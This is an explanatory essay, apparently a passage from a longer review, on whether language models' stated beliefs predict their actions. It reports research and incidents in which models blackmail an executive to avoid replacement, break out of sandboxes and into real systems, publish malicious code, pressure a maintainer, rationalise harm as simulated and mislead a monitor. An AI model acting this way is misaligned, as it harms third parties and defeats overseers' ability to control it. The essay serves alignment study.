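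Text in the context influenced the model's moves much more than the decoded information. When the researchers gave the model reasoning taken from a different decision, its move followed that reasoning, whereas editing its internal activity gave them little control. For the warehouse, this suggests that a prediction about the neighbour is more likely to affect the booking if the agent writes it down first. Even then, much of the writing may come too late to affect the booking, because the model's preferred move typically settled about halfway through its reasoning. Where the text announced a decision, the preference had usually settled about 500 tokens earlier.

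### One belief behind many answers

The strongest evidence that models act on their beliefs comes from *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026). Smolin and Wilder asked whether a single number could predict everything a model says and decides about a case. The cases were patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players in the game Werewolf who might be the werewolf, and pairs of conditions in social science experiments, one of which would produce the higher result. They used 500 cases of each kind and collected 16 different outputs per case, including probability estimates, votes, recommendations and bets at various odds.

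They inferred a degree of belief, z, from some of the outputs and used it to predict the others. For a yes-or-no decision, the equation was

log[p / (1 − p)] = a + b × log[z / (1 − z)]

where p is the probability that the model takes the action. The number b shows how sharply the decision depends on the belief, and a and b together fix the belief at which the model is equally likely to act or not. In the lorry example, that point should be 75%. At a belief of 70%, a model with a b of 1 would still book the lorry 44% of the time, while a model with a b of 20 would do so less than 1% of the time.

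For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of outputs in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models did much worse, and their decisions depended only loosely on the inferred belief. Stronger models came closer to a rule of acting whenever the belief crossed a threshold. The equation also worked for the most capable models on a new subject and when the decision was posed in ways it had not been fitted to. This would have been unlikely if a model had been choosing between kinds of answer by unrelated rules.

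Smolin and Wilder also found that a capable model's stated probability was a fairly good measure of the belief they inferred. Weaker models sometimes seemed to base their answers on one belief but convert it into numbers inconsistently. Such a model might give an event a 60% chance and then turn down a bet on it at two-to-one odds.

This makes the rock, paper, scissors result look partly like a limitation of older models. The tasks also differ, because Smolin and Wilder's models judged one case at a time and didn't have to adapt over 100 rounds. Only the Werewolf task involved other agents, in transcripts of games between AI models. The decisions there were hypothetical, such as whether the model would vote to eliminate a player if this were the last round. High scores are also easier to get when some cases are obvious. Any competent model will rate a very sick patient as more likely to need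 a test than a healthy one, so its estimate and its recommendation will rise together. This agreement is still useful to the warehouse owner, who wants the agent's bookings to follow from its estimates, but it doesn't show that the beliefs are peculiar to the model.

### When the other player is a copy

So far, the neighbour's booking has not depended on the model's choice. If the same model runs both warehouses, it has reason to expect the neighbour to make the same choice, and philosophers disagree about whether the model should take this into account.

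The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box containing $1,000. A highly accurate predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

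Nozick saw two apparently valid ways to reason about this, as *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) explains. An agent that takes both boxes will probably find the opaque one empty. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected winnings are

opaque box alone: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

both boxes: $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000

But the money is already in place, so taking both boxes gives the agent $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, because it treats the agent's choice as evidence about the prediction. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because it considers only the choice's effects.

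A prisoner's dilemma against a copy has the same structure. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, used a game in which two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. If a model cooperates with probability q and its opponent with probability p, the model's expected score is

1 + 2p − q

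For any fixed p, the model scores highest by never cooperating, so causal decision theory recommends defecting. But a copy with the same weights and the same prompt has the same probability of cooperating, so p equals q and the score becomes 1 + p. This is highest when both always cooperate, so evidential decision theory recommends cooperating. The two copies may still make different moves in a given game, because the software samples their tokens separately.

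A copy of a model resembles it in the way simulation theory requires, so the model can best predict the copy by running its own decision procedure.

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues wrote a set of questions about decision problems like Newcomb's, now called DTBench. According to the research group Epoch AI, it has 537 multiple-choice questions, of which 407 have correct answers and test whether a model understands the reasoning. The other 130 ask for attitudes, such as whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Kundu and colleagues report that Oesterheld's group found more capable models leaning further towards evidential decision theory, and that Anthropic saw the same trend when testing Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026. However, an answer to an attitude question is still advice or a self-prediction, and the model doesn't gain or lose anything by giving it.

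Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, telling each that the other agent's decision-making was a given percentage similar to its own. They defined similarity as how alike the two agents were in reasoning about the same strategic problem. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. *CoopEval*, a benchmark of cooperation among language models, likewise found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot games of this kind.

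When the similarity was stated, six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, even 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of runs at 80% similarity, but never at 100%. Each rate comes from ten runs, so differences of 10 or 20 points between neighbouring levels mean little.

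The point at which a model ought to switch depends on what it assumes about a dissimilar opponent. Let b be the chance that the opponent makes the same choice as the model. If the opponent otherwise defects, cooperating is worth 2b and defecting is worth 1, so cooperation pays above 50%. If the opponent otherwise does the opposite, defecting is worth

b + 3(1 − b) = 3 − 2b

and cooperation pays only above 75%. The models' written reasoning usually made the first assumption and occasionally the second. Kundu and colleagues also raised the benefit a player gets from the other's cooperation, which lowered the first threshold to 20% or less. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma 4 31B then cooperated almost always from similarities of 10% to 30% upwards. Since they responded to the payoffs roughly as the calculation predicts, they were probably doing more than reacting to a large percentage.

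The models' reasoning mostly matched their moves too. As similarity rose, the models argued more often that similar reasoners will make the same choice, in up to 96% of their reasoning in some conditions. They seldom mentioned the players' total welfare, so they seem to have cooperated because they expected to score more. GPT-5.4 mini tended to describe the other agent as a separate decision-maker whose choice it could not affect, which is the causal argument for defecting.

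Other results fit evidential decision theory badly. Agreement between two agents is a reason to cooperate only if it is evidence of how the other will play. In some runs, Kundu and colleagues told the models that the similarity score came from random die rolls or coin tosses. Gemini and Claude cooperated at high scores anyway. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognised the score as noise, but still cooperated in about 25% and 67% of runs, respectively, when it was 100%. Gemini, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B even cooperated in some runs when told only that a score existed and was unavailable. Some of this cooperation looks like a response to the suggestion of kinship. Kundu and colleagues note that people are also more helpful to strangers who share their birthday.

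None of this directly shows whether a model that endorses a theory in discussion follows it in play. An experimenter could test this by asking each model the attitude questions in one conversation and having it play the game in another, then checking whether the models that favour cooperating with a copy are the ones that cooperate. If GPT-5.4 mini recommended taking one box but still defected against an exact copy, its stated theory would be a poor guide to its play, whereas if it recommended taking both, defecting would be consistent with its theory. The comparison should include weak and misleading similarity scores, because almost any leaning towards cooperation would produce the right move at 100% similarity.

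In a last set of games, the models judged the similarity themselves. Each read another model's answers to test questions and the reasoning behind them, then rated how similar the two models were, without seeing its own answers. The ratings were high and depended more on the judge than on the model being judged. On a very hard exam, the models' answers agreed so rarely that scores based on agreement led to almost universal defection, with an average of 1.02 points. With the models' own ratings, the average rose to 1.62. The models had overestimated how similarly they answered exam questions, but acting on the estimate made them more alike in the game, because two players who each expect the other to choose as they do will often both cooperate.

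## Does behaviour change when the situation seems real?

In most of the experiments described so far, the model's answer affected nothing outside the conversation, and a capable model could often have worked this out. The warehouse owner needs to know what the model will do with car seats that families are going to use. The model can choose differently for a real consignment than for an imagined one, even when every fact in the inspection report is the same.

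A short description makes it obvious what matters. In a real inbox, the failed report is one attachment among hundreds, and nobody asks the model whether to hold the car seats. With access to the shipping system, the model also has more options, and it can reach a bad outcome through steps that each look harmless. By the two-hundredth step, its context is mostly a record of its own efforts to clear the orders, which may make it more likely to keep clearing them. If the model infers that the warehouse is a test, it may conclude that nobody will receive the car seats and that releasing them is harmless.

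Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested. It makes good test results harder to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute found that two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, did not spontaneously try to sabotage safety research, but it couldn't rule out that evaluation awareness had changed their behaviour.

A person in an emergency sees and hears things that a questionnaire about one doesn't convey. A language model receives tokens in both cases and has to infer from them whether the situation is real, and it can get this wrong.

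### Do questionnaire answers carry over to agents?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argued in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (March 2026) that researchers shouldn't infer an agent's behaviour from a model's answers about short scenarios. An agent is a model inside a scaffold, which is software that assembles the model's inputs, stores its memory and carries out its commands. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young think the scaffold changes what the model reads, what it can do, how long it interacts with its surroundings and how it processes information.

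One of their examples is a model that works inside an AI company. In the questionnaire version, the model reads that the company will retire its weights tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is asked whether it would. In the agent's version, the news is in a cheerful email about a software update, surrounded by lunch plans and a fire-safety policy. Nobody mentions copying. The agent would have to realise that the update affects it, think of making a copy and work out how. We can't infer from a model's "no" on the questionnaire whether it would think of copying itself as an agent, or what it would do if the idea occurred to it.

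Some of the evidence bears directly on this question. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models which usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out as agents. MacDiarmid and colleagues applied standard post-training to a misaligned model, which then behaved well in chat but not in agentic tasks. Strakhov and Claude also found reversals on short matched dilemmas. Other evidence is less relevant. A model with tools scored 27.3% on questions about dates, compared with 3.9% for a similar model without them. This shows that agents can do more, but not that they make different moral choices.

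Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young consider two ways an answer could still predict behaviour. The model might process the description just as it would the real situation, which is close to what simulation theory proposes for people. They doubt this because models can often distinguish tests from real situations and small changes in wording change their answers. Alternatively, the model might predict its own behaviour. It would need information about how it would act and would have to report this accurately. Pretraining text can't contain a record of the model's behaviour, since the model doesn't exist yet, and post-training gives it little incentive to learn how it behaves. They accept that Binder and colleagues found some self-prediction after training, but consider an agent's conduct much harder to predict.

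They also cite studies of people. FeldmanHall and colleagues compared real and hypothetical moral choices and found that the two differed more when the hypothetical version gave less context. Bostyn and colleagues found that answers to dilemmas like the trolley problem, in which harming one individual would spare several, didn't predict what people did when they faced a real one. Studies of professional ethicists suggest that expertise doesn't remove the difference between what people say and what they do. Ethicists vote and answer students' emails about as often as other academics, and return library books less often.

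The best reply is that questionnaires may still work, though they need checking. If people's hypothetical choices come closer to their real ones when they have more context, a fuller description might also bring a model's answers closer to its behaviour. An experimenter can paste the whole inbox into the hypothetical version, which is much easier than recreating an emergency for a person. Some narrow questions already pass such a check. For example, the models tested by Slama and colleagues gave advice that closely followed their stated preferences. Tests of agents have a similar weakness, because a model may behave differently in a scaffold that the experimenter didn't try.

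Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept much of this. They call the matter an open empirical question and allow that questionnaires may be valid for narrow risks in chat. They also suggest testing whether a questionnaire can detect models trained to misbehave. Their conclusion seems right for broad claims such as "this model is safe", because a few rare actions can make such a claim false, and short scenarios are unlikely to include them.

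### Blackmail in a fictional company

In 2025, Anthropic published experiments on what it called agentic misalignment, in which a model deliberately chooses a harmful action that nobody asked for. Sixteen models each played an AI agent named Alex, which controlled a fictional company's email. The emails revealed that an executive was about to replace Alex and was having an affair. Anthropic wrote the scenario so that blackmail seemed to be the only way to stop him.

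In one version, Alex had instructions to serve American interests and the company was abandoning that goal. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96 of 100 runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80. With the threat of replacement but no conflict over goals, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 86 runs. When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone. Some models called the blackmail unethical in their reasoning and then went ahead.

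The researchers then added a notice telling Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. They ran this version 500 times.

| What Claude Opus 4 said about the situation | Share of runs | Blackmail rate in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| It was a real deployment | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| It was an evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |

In the other 13.8% of runs, the model reached no verdict on whether the scene was real. The model may have behaved better when it thought someone was testing it, in which case tests would understate how often it would misbehave in real use. Anthropic was cautious about this interpretation because a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what causes its choice. The comparison also doesn't show that the verdict caused the behaviour, since something earlier in a run could have made the model more likely both to call the scene real and to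 blackmail.

The notice itself seems to have had a large effect. The two groups in the table contribute the following to the overall blackmail rate:

0.214 × 55.1% + 0.648 × 6.5% = 16.0%

Even if the model had blackmailed the executive in every run without a verdict, the overall rate would be only 29.8%, compared with at least 86% without the notice. Anthropic suggests that models normally assume a situation is real unless something prompts them to question it. But even in the runs it called real, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail much less often than in the original experiment. Perhaps some doubt remained, or thinking about the situation made blackmail less likely.

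These models are old now, and Anthropic has since used training that reduced agentic misalignment in later Claude models. Coercion by agents has also occurred outside tests. In a case Anthropic described in 2026, a volunteer who maintains the software library matplotlib rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting it.

### Playing along or acting the same anyway

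Claude Opus 4 misbehaved less when its output described the scenario as a test. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often misbehaved even when its output described the scenario as artificial.

One explanation is that such a model is playing along. It treats the scene as fiction and does what the story seems to call for, much as it would write a thriller about a dishonest manager. It would then behave well once it was convinced that real people were involved. The other explanation is that it would act the same way anyway, and its remark about the scene has no influence on its choice. A single misconduct rate can't distinguish these explanations, because that rate combines two others:

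p(misconduct) = p(judges it real) × p(misconduct | judges it real) + p(judges it artificial) × p(misconduct | judges it artificial)

If the model is playing along with a fiction, its rate of misconduct is close to zero when it judges the scene to be real and high when it judges the scene to be artificial. If that judgment doesn't influence its behaviour, the two rates are equal. To find out which is true, an experimenter has to vary the evidence that the scene is artificial and see whether the behaviour changes.

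Playing along would still be dangerous if the model sometimes mistook a real situation for an artificial one. Suppose it releases 80% of the consignments of faulty car seats that it considers artificial and none that it considers real. If it mistakes a quarter of the real faulty consignments for test data, it will release 0.25 × 80% = 20% of them. If the owner asked whether it would ever ship real car seats that had failed inspection, it would honestly answer no.

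### Live systems mistaken for simulations

Models made this kind of mistake in 2026. That September, Anthropic published an analysis of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems. Each model was doing a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to find a piece of data hidden on a practice network. Its prompt said it had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment and left the connection open. The models therefore had good reason to assume at first that everything they could reach was simulated.

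In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions over many hours. It published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies checking new software. The model then used what it obtained from one of those machines to enter a real company's database.

Mythos 5's reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation. It clearly described what it saw as evidence of a real system in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It treated the evidence as simulated in 72% of cases and ignored the question in the rest. When fresh copies of the model were shown the same evidence one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. So the model could recognise a real system, but did so far less often during its task.

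The researchers also replayed the run, paused it at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the software, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. This fell to 15% by about action 250 and was close to zero when it published the software, around action 1,400. The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. The model acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when the researchers described the question as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise.

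To test whether the model's beliefs affected its actions, the researchers edited the record just before it committed to its plan. When they added signs that the system was real, the model said the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. It still went beyond the exercise in about 45% of runs, much as before, which is evidence against the view that it was simply playing along. But when the researchers added a line stating that the system was live and on the public internet, the model never published the software by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so.

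Mythos 5 seems to have treated any doubt that the harm was real as permission to continue. When it admitted some chance of real harm, such as 10%, and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. A 10% chance of attacking a stranger would normally be a good reason to stop and check. Anthropic calls the model's reasoning biased, and thinks the model's commitment to its plan affected how it interpreted the evidence.

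Another experiment supports this explanation. The researchers reminded the model that only the systems named in its task were in bounds. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns separated the two. Without a reminder it never stopped. A short hypothetical question is similar to a fresh reminder, because the relevant rule usually appears close to the decision. The warehouse agent might have read the rule about failed inspections hundreds of steps earlier.

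After its practice target shut down, an unreleased Anthropic research model spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real, and wrongly concluded that it had found a complete replica. It then broke into an unrelated system, but stopped when it recognised a real company's name. That may have been lucky, since in replays from the same point it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When the researchers inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying that the situation was real, it always backed off. When the sentence said that the situation was simulated, it never did. The stated belief could therefore change this model's actions.

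The researchers also asked the research model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers, it said it would not. In 210 of those 225, it continued with the task anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it planned to do.

Many off-line plans have a weakness because a question about a real target tells the model that the target is real, while an agent has to judge that for itself. If the warehouse model says it would hold real car seats, it may be right and still not hold these ones, because it may decide that they are test data. A hypothetical question can therefore leave out part of the model's decision procedure, which is how it judges whether a situation is real.

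Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. While looking for a fictional company, it found a real one with almost the same name. It knew the company was real and said so in 89% of its answers, but in 75% of its answers to a separate question it said it had permission to proceed. In replays, it acted against the company's system about 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the business had existed for years barely changed this rate (67%), but a banner denying access reduced it to 23%, and a direct prohibition reduced it to zero. Making the scene more realistic would therefore have been the wrong remedy, because the model's mistake was about permission.

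The fourth model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, accidentally made its exercise impossible and tried to give up eight times. A software fault prevented it from stopping, and it eventually broke into an outside system. In its reasoning, it never described its surroundings as simulated, but it usually treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise. It might have done no harm if it had been able to quit. When the researchers let the research model abandon its task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

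It is unclear whether Mythos 5 privately doubted what it wrote. Anthropic used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into ordinary language. In 19% of the actions where the model's reasoning mentioned a simulation, the tool's output suggested that the surroundings were real. The tool's output can be made up, and Anthropic considers this evidence weak. The stated reasoning nevertheless persuaded an AI monitor, which flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning, but about half when the researchers removed it.

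### Later Claude models

Anthropic then built simulated versions of these situations to compare its models. In one set of tests, a cybersecurity exercise's only solution was outside the permitted systems. In another, a model doing ordinary technical work couldn't finish without trying to get out of its sandbox, the closed environment that is supposed to contain it. The table shows how often each model took a severely harmful action in the first set and tried to get out in the second.

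| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The rates show that Mythos 5 was unusually willing to cause harm, and that newer models improved more on the sandbox than on the cybersecurity exercise. They aren't estimates of how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use, because an AI auditor was trying to provoke them.

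In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had said that something about the situation was fake. In about a quarter of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. The model was right about what was fake, since the whole scene was a simulation, which makes the results hard to interpret. A model that harms only simulated people might be harmless, but Mythos 5 had used the same reasoning on the real internet. Anthropic suggests that models may learn to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, because many training environments are simulations.

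### Replaying an attack on real people

A separate incident took place at AISI in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters to measure what models could do in a cybersecurity exercise. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, a model acted against real people or organisations without permission. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

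In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. He refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. In several runs, a mistake in the prompt had made the exercise seem impossible to solve within the rules. But the model also behaved this way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

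iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the model decided in its reasoning that GitHub, the website hosting the project, was probably real, but still treated the developers there as part of the test. Asking only whether the model believed its surroundings were real would have missed this difference.

AISI then replayed the situation in simulation to find out why the model had behaved this way. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, October 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), adds that the model frequently gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. Models from other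 developers showed similar problems, though less prominently.

These results favour the view that Mythos 5 would act the same way if the situation were real. If it had been acting that way only because it thought the situation was fake, it should have held back in the situations where it said that real people would suffer. But it may have believed the people were real when asked about them, and found reasons to think they weren't when it had a task to finish. In that case, its answer to the direct question would still be a poor guide to its behaviour.

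Anthropic's experiments had seemed more encouraging, since an explicit statement that a system was live stopped Mythos 5 from publishing its software there. The two findings may be compatible. Anthropic's statement settled whether the system was real directly before the model's next action, whereas in AISI's replay the model often concluded through its own reasoning that its targets were simulated. The statement was also about a computer, while AISI's question was about people, and a model may treat a website as real but still treat its users as actors.

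Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or evaluation awareness explains the improvement. Comparing only the runs in which a model doesn't mention testing would help a little, but the model could have noticed the test without saying so. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count misconduct as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model says the scene is simulated.

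## Does training a model's reasoning about others change how it acts?

The warehouse model's advice to managers might match its own decisions just because it learned both from the same management textbooks. Changing the advice and checking whether the decisions also change is more informative. Developers could train the model only on conversations in which it advises managers, until it tells them to hold faulty goods more often, and then give it control of the shipping system. If it now holds more faulty car seats itself, the training must have changed something that its advice and actions share.

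The strength of the link can be written as

transfer = change in the model's own choices / change in its advice

If the rate at which the model recommends holding rises from 60% to 90%, and its own rate of holding rises from 50% to 65%, the transfer is 15/30 = 0.5. The developers would also have to train a second copy on the same number of unrelated conversations and subtract the effect, because any extra training can change behaviour. Even then, they wouldn't know whether the training had altered how the model weighs a late delivery against a dangerous product or had made everything it writes more cautious.

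### Learning from other people's dilemmas

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, ran something close to this experiment at Anthropic. Claude models had blackmailed an executive in a fictional company, and the researchers wanted to prevent this kind of misconduct. Their main measure averaged three tests, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs.

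The researchers first tried training on cases similar to the tests. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not use the unethical method. Training on these lowered the misconduct rate only to 15%.

Kutasov and colleagues then generated new responses to such scenarios with an instruction added to the prompt, such as to act openly and within established rules, and deleted the instruction before training. The AI still behaved well in every transcript they kept, but it was more likely to explain its ethical reasons. In one, it considers its duty not to falsify records and its opposition to deception, then looks for a proper channel for its complaint. Training on these responses lowered the rate to about 3%.

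In the advice data, someone other than the model faces the dilemma. A user describes a situation in which breaking a norm or getting around oversight would achieve a reasonable goal, and the model gives a considered answer. The data contain only chat, whereas the tests require the model to act through tools.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount (tokens) | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
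| Cases like the tests, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the tests, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on advice therefore worked as well as 28 times as much training on cases like the tests. (Kutasov and colleagues describe the final rate as zero in their introduction, but their later figures imply about 1%.) The model trained on advice also did best on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which checks for misconduct in a much wider range of situations. Training on cases like the tests had reduced misconduct on the tests but not on held-out audits, which made the tests less useful as a warning.

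This is good evidence that a model's advice and its conduct have something in common, but the advice data contained more than judgments about other people. In a published example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network an automated system should be allowed to disrupt without human approval. The model declines to recommend a number and says that operations teams, executives and possibly regulators should be involved in the decision, so it is deferring to humans itself while advising someone about oversight. Although users faced the dilemmas, the researchers chose the lessons with the model's own failures in mind. They started from a description of the misconduct they wanted to prevent and asked Claude for relevant principles and scenarios.

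The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step the misconduct rate was 19%, barely better than with no training. This may not count against a shared decision procedure, even though the model was still practising advice on ethical dilemmas, because the answers before rewriting came from Sonnet 4 itself, prompted to follow the constitution. They may have been close to what it would have said anyway, and training a model to give advice it already gives shouldn't change its actions much. Measuring the model's advice before and after training on these answers would show whether the training changed it.

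### A procedure, a character or a way of reasoning

The advice could have changed at least three things. Sonnet 4 might use one decision procedure for both the user's dilemma and its own, so that correcting it in one case corrects it in the other. The training might have strengthened the persona of a conscientious assistant, which then appears more reliably when the model has tools. Or the model might have learned a general habit of ethical reasoning that it can apply to any problem, even if it previously used different procedures for the user's dilemma and its own.

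In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the prompt gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of calling it Claude. This supports the persona explanation, because the name doesn't change the dilemma. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treats such a prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and falls back on how AIs in stories behave, because Anthropic's earlier safety training consisted mostly of chat without tools. The model still misbehaved quite often when it was called Claude.

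The researchers also trained models on text that contained no examples of the assistant responding to a user. Some of it discussed the constitution in the style of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. The rest was fiction about AIs that behave well, including stories that narrate a character's thoughts as it sets boundaries or copes with criticism. Many of these stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and the researchers didn't base them on blackmail. In experiments that started from a pretrained model and added the same generic chat training each time, training on a large mixture of documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

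A story about an AI staying calm with a rude customer gives a model little practice at deciding whether to blackmail anyone. Such stories still help, which is easier to explain if the model learns from them what sort of character an AI is. But the stories show characters reasoning, so they may also have strengthened a general way of thinking through problems. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features of the stories were necessary.

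In the earlier mixture formula, training can raise p(persona | prompt) for a careful character, or it can change p(action | persona), what a given character does. An experimenter could distinguish these effects by repeating the name change after the advice training. If the training changed how the model weighs dilemmas in general, an AI with another name should improve about as much as Claude. If it only strengthened the Claude persona, the gap between the names should remain or grow.

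A model can also learn what a character thinks without fully adopting the character's views. After the constitution training, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. Kutasov and colleagues still found this gap in Claude Opus 4.5. Evidently, a question about Claude's views can work as an observer frame even when Claude is the one answering.

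The evidence for general ethical reasoning comes mainly from training cases that resembled the tests, where training on good behaviour with fuller reasons worked much better than training on good behaviour alone. The extra instruction could have changed other things in the responses, such as how openly the AI dealt with its employer. Still, it is hard to see why the rate would fall from 15% to 3% if only the final choice mattered.

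Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, show more clearly that the reasons a model is taught for its preferences affect how it acts. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One copy's documents explained these preferences as coming from valuing affordable things, and the other's as coming from valuing American things. They then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

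The conversations were identical, so the difference must come from the documents. What a model has read about the reasons for a choice can therefore determine how it extends that choice to new situations. The outcomes were stated preferences, though, and nobody tested whether the models would follow them when spending money.

Li and colleagues tested agents on a version of the company scenario. Training on both documents about the intended attitude to being replaced and examples of the model discussing it in conversation cut the misconduct rate from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Training on conversations alone, even with written reasoning, left the rates at 48% and 14%. Documents alone also did much worse than the combination, so describing good conduct seems not to be enough without some practice. With enough conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3's rate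 approached zero without the documents.

Their comparison of rules with explanations gives less support to the idea that only reasons generalise. Explaining the values behind five rules improved conduct, but so did expanding the rules into many detailed ones. One advantage of explanations was that Qwen2.5 less often reinterpreted its safety rules to justify harm. The rate was 20% with the bare rules, 12% with more rules and 2% with explanations.

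Another possibility is that a model picks up traits from whichever model wrote its training data. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026), Engels and Nanda of Google DeepMind traced blackmail by a version of Gemini largely to the model that had written the example responses it was trained on. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the responses with another model's removed the blackmail, but deleting both the prompts and the responses did not. The researchers couldn't identify which features of the text carried the trait.

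This complicates the result of the rewriting step in *Teaching Claude Why*. Sonnet 4 both rewrote the answers and was trained on them, so it can't simply have picked up the habits of a better model. But it had the constitution in context when it rewrote the answers, and might have left traces of its better behaviour in them that are unrelated to the advice. Having an unrelated model paraphrase the answers, keeping the same recommendations and reasons, would help to rule this out.

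None of these experiments isolates a shared decision procedure, because good advice, good character and good reasoning would all lead to the same actions. A morally neutral habit would make a better test. Developers could train the warehouse model to advise managers to inspect the heaviest of several equally suspect consignments first, then see whether it does so itself. Starting with the heaviest is no kinder or more honest than starting with another, so a stronger conscience wouldn't explain the change. A second copy should only read that some managers follow this rule, to check that the first copy isn't just using a rule it has recently seen.

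### Reading about other AIs

Training on documents about AIs is a broader version of the same intervention, because the documents describe what other agents do and why. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters and varied only the training data about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AIs in high-stakes situations behaving well for one model and badly for the other.

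The researchers then gave each model scenarios with two options and recorded how often it chose the bad one. The documents covered the scenarios in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

| Pretraining text | Scenarios covered by the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
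| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

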